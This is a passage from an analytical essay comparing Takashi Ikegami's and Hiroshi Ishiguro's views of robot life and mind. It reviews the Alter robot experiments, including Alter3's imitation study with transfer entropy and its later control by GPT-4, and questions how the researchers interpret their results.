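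An arm can also satisfy this test by hardly moving, because an arm that stays put is already at the computer's target position. This is less likely here because the network's activity was more varied in the second half of the test than in the first, so the network had not just gone quiet, although varied firing does not guarantee varied movement. When the researchers fed the network random noise for comparison, its activity scattered widely and showed no development over time. This suggests that the gradual change in the real test came from the link between the network and the arms.

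Masumori calls these results preliminary. He describes the first task as a desire to greet people and the second as a desire to control the body, but "desire" is his interpretation, and the data fit others equally well. Raising a hand switched off the signal that a visitor had caused while the visitor was still there, so Alter could also be described as trying to make people go away. The experiment shows that a simple local rule can produce useful behaviour in a large, unreliable body without anyone specifying the movements, as Ikegami's approach predicts, but it doesn't establish whether the robot wanted anything.

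### How people received Alter

Many visitors watched Alter for a long time, and quite a few told the team that they did not get bored. Masumori suggests that people seldom tire of watching an animal because it acts by itself and occasionally does something unexpected, and that Alter had the same effect. This is plausible, but he gives no counts or viewing times. The researchers also did not show visitors the same body moving at random or replaying a recording, so nobody knows how much the network contributed to their interest.

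Google Arts & Culture's *Alter* explains that the museum offered a different comparison, showing Alter next to Otonaroid, an android that looks human, so that visitors could think about lifelikeness through both movement and appearance. This may have worked well as an exhibit, but it could not show which of the two mattered, because the robots differed in both.

Press coverage was less philosophical. Nextgov called Alter "exceedingly creepy" and said that a neural network entirely governed its movements, without mentioning the pattern generator. Kohei Ogawa, one of the developers, admitted to Nextgov that Alter didn't look like a human or really move like one, but said that "it certainly has a presence".

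The Japan Media Arts Festival gave Alter an Excellence Award in its art division. The juror Hideki Nakazawa said it combined two opposite methods, top-down control and bottom-up creation. As part of his praise, he also called the robot "a regression", because it was a rejection of the android technology of the time and could not answer people in fluent speech. Many visitors had still watched it with enthusiasm, which he took as evidence that odd behaviour can be lifelike and have "a certain weird beauty".

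Another jury, at the Austrian festival Ars Electronica, gave Alter an Award of Distinction and reached the opposite verdict on its direction. Ars Electronica's *Interactive Art+* quotes the jurors as saying that it "represents a step forward in android science projects". The two juries probably judged Alter by different standards. It was a step back for anyone who wanted an android that could pass as a person, as Repliee had to behind the curtain, but a step forward for those who, like Sinapayen, wanted movements that looked natural without looking human.

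## Where the two authors disagree, and what later experiments show

The Alter team wrote in its statement for the STARTS Prize, a European award for work that combines technology and art, that Ikegami and Ishiguro both ask "What is life?" but have different hypotheses. The statement does not explain them, but the two men's other texts show where they differ.

### The observer and the system

Ishiguro places the mind in the observer's response, because he thinks people have no definition of a human being and recognise one another from outward signs. Ikegami looks at the system instead. On the Miraikan website, he asks whether something without cells or DNA could be alive, and why today's robots are not. The possible reasons he considers are all about the robot: it cannot copy itself, it has no free will, or it has no motives of its own.

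The two authors would judge Alter differently when it was alone in a room. Its pattern generator kept it moving, so whatever Ikegami would count as lifelike continued. In Ishiguro's view, it had no mind until someone came in and responded to it. A Geminoid with a skilled operator is the opposite case. Visitors treat it as a person, but the activity that would matter to Ikegami is in the operator's body, in another room.

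They differ less about human appearance than their careers suggest. Ishiguro began with exact copies of people, but had removed most of the likeness by the time he built the Telenoid. Ikegami has moved towards human likeness. In the abstract of an online talk, *Off-loaded Mind and Communication Musicality* (2021), he lists three elements that make an android behave like a human, putting appearance before autonomy and communication. He writes that appearance "prepares them to be treated as people". Ikegami therefore sees a human look as a way to start an exchange, while Ishiguro sees it as one of the signs by which people recognise a human being.

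They also design behaviour differently. Ishiguro usually works from the top down because his experiments depend on changing one feature at a time. Ikegami prefers to let behaviour emerge from the bottom up because, as he said of artificial ants, a scripted creature moves the way its designer would describe it. Both methods have drawbacks. A scripted android rarely surprises the person who wrote its script, but when movement comes from a thousand interacting neurons, nobody can remove one feature without affecting the rest.

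Ikegami and Ishiguro both believe that one learns what life and mind are by building things. Ishiguro told Jiang and colleagues that making robots helps people understand human beings, or at least gives them ideas, because clear definitions are missing. Ikegami's whole field rests on the same belief. Experiments with the third robot in the Alter series applied this approach to the question on which the two disagree.

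### How Alter3 imitates

Alter3 has 43 air-driven axes and, unlike the first Alter, working cameras in its eyes. In *Personogenesis Through Imitating Human Behavior in a Humanoid Robot "Alter3"*, Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2021) used it to study how a robot might become a person, a process they call personogenesis. They say this includes acquiring free will. They begin with imitation because human infants copy adults' facial expressions and gestures very early.

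The robot's program works in a loop:

1. The software OpenPose finds the head, shoulders, elbows and wrists of the person nearest the centre of the camera image, and the program converts their positions into joint angles.
2. Before Alter3 moves, a self-simulator draws the posture that those angles would produce.
3. The program compares the simulated movement with the person's by optical flow, which measures how much each part of an image moves from one frame to the next. If the two are close enough, Alter3 carries on copying.
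4. If they differ too much over 15 frames, the program searches the robot's memory for the stored movement that looks most like what the camera sees, and Alter3 performs that instead.

The memory holds 50 chunks of about three seconds each, or about two and a half minutes in all, and each new chunk replaces the oldest. If OpenPose detects nobody for 100 frames, the program replays chunks at random, which the researchers compare to dreaming.

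Each command combines the copied or remembered movement, with a weight of 0.9, and the output of a spiking neural network that receives no outside input, with a weight of 0.1. Alter3 then stores the altered movement as a new memory, so the changes accumulate. If Alter3 replays each new version in turn, the original movement's weight falls below half after seven replays (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Masumori and colleagues liken this to Darwinian evolution. The comparison is reasonable, since movements are copied with variations and the visitor's movements help determine which ones Alter3 copies next.

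The researchers still designed much of the loop themselves. They gave the robot a ready-made self-simulator and adjusted the simulator's joint limits by hand, so the robot did not have to learn its "self-image", which is a drawing of its posture.

### Who follows whom

To find out whether the robot was following the person or the person the robot, the researchers used transfer entropy. This measures how much the past of one series of events improves a prediction of another series, beyond what the second series' own past already provides. From J to I, it is

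T(J→I) = Σ p(x, a, b) log [ p(x | a, b) / p(x | a) ]

Here *x* is the next value of I, *a* is the recent past of I, and *b* is the recent past of J. The sum runs over all combinations of the three, and the researchers used three past steps for each series. If J's past does not improve the prediction of *x*, the two probabilities inside the brackets are equal and the logarithm is zero.

Suppose a person raises or lowers an arm at random at every step, and a robot copies each move one step later. The robot's next position is equally likely to be up or down given only its own past, but the person's past determines it. The transfer entropy from person to robot is therefore log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. The transfer entropy from robot to person is zero, because the robot's past doesn't help predict the person's next move.

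The experiment took place at the NRW-Forum, an exhibition hall in Düsseldorf, between 26 April and 4 May 2019. Visitors could stay as long as they liked, and the researchers told them only that Alter3 could imitate human motion. Each of the six sessions lasted 100,000 frames, or four to five hours. While Alter3 was copying directly, transfer entropy was higher from person to robot than from robot to person (Mann–Whitney U-test, n = 6, p = 0.0025). This is about the lowest p-value the test can give with six sessions. When copying failed and Alter3 used its memory with a person still in front of it, transfer entropy was higher from robot to person (p = 0.0227).

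Masumori and colleagues conclude that when the robot fails to copy a person, the person tends to copy the robot. They call this spontaneous switching of roles a necessary condition of personogenesis. It may well be what happened in Düsseldorf, but the measurements allow other explanations. Transfer entropy detects dependence rather than resemblance, so it would also rise if a visitor stepped back whenever the robot jerked. Alter3 also doesn't track the person's joints while it replays a memory, so the flow from person to robot should fall then whatever the visitor does. Because the tests compared the two directions within each mode, that fall could account for much of the reversal. Showing visitors a recording of Alter3 would have helped test whether their behaviour depended on the robot's ability to respond, since they might have followed the recording just as closely.

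The researchers also plotted the robot's postures on a two-dimensional map. The map differed between sessions, and they suggest that different "personalities" emerged from different surroundings. A simpler explanation is that different people came to each session. When nobody came, the spontaneous activity gradually overwrote the stored movements, and Alter3 became almost still. This result fits poorly with Ikegami's 2021 talk, in which he defined autonomy as needing no external input to decide what to do. Masumori and colleagues themselves write that the system "can only operate as a system when it interacts with humans".

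### Two robots, two headsets and a mirror

Ikegami's group then let Alter3 and its predecessor, Alter2, imitate each other. In *Can Mutual Imitation Generate Open-Ended Evolution?*, Ikegami (2021) asked whether the exchange could keep producing new movements "that are distinguishable to us". Open-ended evolution means novelty that does not run out, and he knows of only two cases, the evolution of life and the development of human technology.

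Alter2 and Alter3 run the same program in different bodies. According to Ikegami's slides, the difference in bodies makes them less likely to settle into one pose and stop when they copy each other. Neither can copy the other exactly, and the errors disturb any pose that is about to become fixed. When the group put Alter3 in front of a mirror, its reflection had the same body and responded without delay, and Alter3 soon came to rest with its hands down.

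In another trial, people "possessed" the robots. Each wore a virtual-reality headset, saw through a robot's eyes and moved its body as if it were their own. Ikegami found that exchanges between a human and a robot were far more dynamic and complex than those between two robots. In his talk he added that a possessed robot made its partner move in more complex ways.

The possession trial is the most informative of these because it keeps the robot's body and changes what controls it. It suggests that people's richer exchanges did not come just from having better bodies. Ikegami sums up the series with the phrase "Minds are contagious", but the results suggest a limit to how far minds spread. If they spread in this way, two robots should be able to keep an exchange lively without a person. The robots did pick up movements, but people seem to have done most of the inventing. Ikegami might reply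 that this takes time, since he compares the Alters to children raised by other people. But Alter3 had only two and a half minutes of memory in Düsseldorf, which would give it little time to develop.

### Has Ikegami moved towards Ishiguro?

In 2008 Ikegami looked for autonomy in flies that wandered regardless of their surroundings. By 2021 his account of autonomy required a person. In his article on cognitive science as a theory of life, he names two things that keep a robot from merely compressing what it encounters: interaction with a human being, and the rewriting of its own memories, which happens because the robot cannot learn. The International House of Japan, introducing a talk he gave with Alter3, says the series was developed to study how people would react to an autonomous robot, an aim much like Ishiguro's.

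Ikegami comes closest to Ishiguro's view in a spring 2023 magazine conversation with the philosopher Masahiro Morioka. He remarks that sad music is not sad, and that the cells of a sad person aren't sad either, then asks whether sadness is a meaning that an outside observer supplies. Ishiguro would presumably say yes. But Ikegami leaves the question open, and in the same conversation he says that some things about a system can be seen only from inside it. A test based on observers' responses would miss them.

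Ishiguro and Ikegami also disagree about what an encounter between a person and a robot requires. Ishiguro needs only the person to respond, while Ikegami needs the robot to change too, as when a visitor's gesture enters its memory and comes back altered. A film of Alter3 that made people wave back might satisfy Ishiguro, but it could not satisfy Ikegami, because nothing the audience did would affect the film. Ikegami has thus moved from locating the mind inside the machine to locating it between person and machine, as in the book's title, but he does not place it wholly in the observer. His best evidence for this move, however, is the same kind Ishiguro uses, since the reversal in Düsseldorf is a finding about how visitors behaved.

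### GPT-4 in the robot's body

When they wrote the book, neither man had a machine that could talk fluently. In 2023 Ikegami's group connected Alter3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, and described the result in a preprint, *From Text to Motion* (Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami, 2023). The same three researchers published a revised version, *From text to motion* (2025), in a journal.

The user types an action, such as taking a selfie. A first prompt makes GPT-4 expand this into about ten lines of exaggerated description, which might start with a joyful smile and then a raised right hand. A second prompt lists the robot's joints and what their numbers mean, and GPT-4 turns each line of the description into 20 or 30 lines of code that move the robot. Nobody trained GPT-4 on Alter3, though both prompts included worked examples.

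The researchers showed videos of the robot to 124 people recruited online, who rated from 1 to 5 how adequately it expressed each action. Nine videos showed movements generated by GPT-4, and three showed Alter3 moving at random under a label that GPT-4 had made up. The raters scored GPT-4's movements significantly higher than the random ones. The selfie scored 2.7 and pretending to be a ghost 3.4. A story in which the robot eats popcorn at the cinema and realises that the popcorn belongs to the person next to it scored 3.9, although it had scored only 3.0 in the preprint, with 107 raters. Playing heavy metal on a guitar scored 4.2 after a person had corrected the movement about five times with remarks such as "Raise your left arm a bit higher". Alter3 needed these corrections because it could not detect how high its hand was.

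These scores show that GPT-4 can make a robot mime a description recognisably, but not that anyone found the robot more alive. The baseline was movement without a purpose, although Ikegami had once treated such movement as the root of natural intelligence. Yoshida and colleagues say that the robot's emotional displays are "programmed reactions rather than genuine emotions".

The study also gives some reason to doubt that one learns by building. The researchers learned that GPT-4, a model trained on text, can supply plausible numbers for eight facial actuators when a line calls for "a beaming smile". But they had not put that knowledge into the model, and making the robot smile did not show them how GPT-4 arrived at the numbers.

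For the preprint, the group also gave Alter3 six GPT-4 characters, including a physicist, a poet and a ten-year-old girl, who talked to one another and to visitors at a conference in Sapporo. When left to themselves for long enough, the characters ended up saying almost nothing but "good-bye" until a human stepped in. The result was much the same as with the two robots, which used gestures instead of words. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may not get stuck like this.

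### Looking for a self

A further study tested for what philosophers call a minimal self, the sense that one controls one's actions and that one's body is one's own. Yoshida, Baba and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Self in Humanoid Robot "Alter3" Driven by Large Language Model*, put the robot in front of a mirror and instructed GPT-4 to find out whether it controlled the robot's body. GPT-4 chose a movement, took a picture and had the picture described in words. In ten trials the body moved as commanded, and in another ten it moved at random, whatever the command. GPT-4 answered correctly in eight trials of each kind.

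That is better than guessing, but the prompt had mentioned the mirror. When the researchers removed the mention, the program described the reflection as a robot that might be programmed to follow its movements. They accept that Alter3 did not pass the mirror test, but say it correctly judged whether it was in control, even though it did not recognise itself.

They also showed GPT-4 pictures of a knife pointed at the robot's hand. When the hand appeared at a natural angle, the program pulled it back in all five trials. When they rotated the picture by 90 degrees, it tried in all five trials to pick up the knife or let go of it. Yoshida and colleagues take the withdrawal as a sign of a feeling of ownership over the hand. That is hard to accept, because Alter3 has no sense of touch, the prompt asked for emotional expressions, and GPT-4 had learned from a lot of writing about how people react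 to knives. The researchers themselves say the reaction is probably a "programmed response".

### What each view implies for fluent machines

On Ishiguro's view, a fluent android has as much of a mind as people attribute to it, so he has little reason to ask what the language model inside it is doing. But this view implies that the same android could have a mind in one household and not in another. He can avoid this by leaving the decision to society, but then whether the android has a mind would depend on the outcome of a public debate, even if the machine itself stayed the same.

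Ikegami used a different standard in 2016, when he treated mere cleverness as a side effect of artificial life. By that standard, a model that waits for a prompt looks like Doraemon's gadgets without Doraemon. The 2025 paper likewise calls the language model "complex but non-autonomous". It attributes the spontaneity of Alter3's behaviour to the large amount of human writing the model draws on and to the complicated scenes in front of the robot's cameras. In one laboratory trial, Alter3 looked at a room, generated a sentence saying that the room was cluttered with cables and should be tidied, and waved its arms as if to clean. The researchers describe this as the robot finding meaning without explicit prompting. But the kind of prompt they describe for such trials asks what action the robot wants to take, which already encourages the model to answer with a desire.

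They also propose that subjective experience might come from failed prediction. A language model in a body would keep receiving signals that contradicted its predictions, and feeling might begin with the surprise it could never eliminate. This is Ikegami's boldest recent claim, and it locates the mind in the system again. But it doesn't explain why failed predictions would produce feeling in a robot when nobody thinks a weather-forecasting program feels surprised by its daily errors. The GPT-4 motion study could not test the idea because it did not use the robot's cameras, and the program could not compare a movement's result with a prediction.

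Yoshida and colleagues say the next step is to combine the language model with the robot's own internal dynamics. This would allow a direct test of the dispute. Researchers could run Alter3 twice with the same language model, once with the spontaneous network connected and once without, and ask visitors to talk to both versions. If visitors could not tell them apart, Ishiguro would have no grounds for preferring either. Ikegami would still say that only the connected version had any activity of its own, but he would need to show what difference that made.
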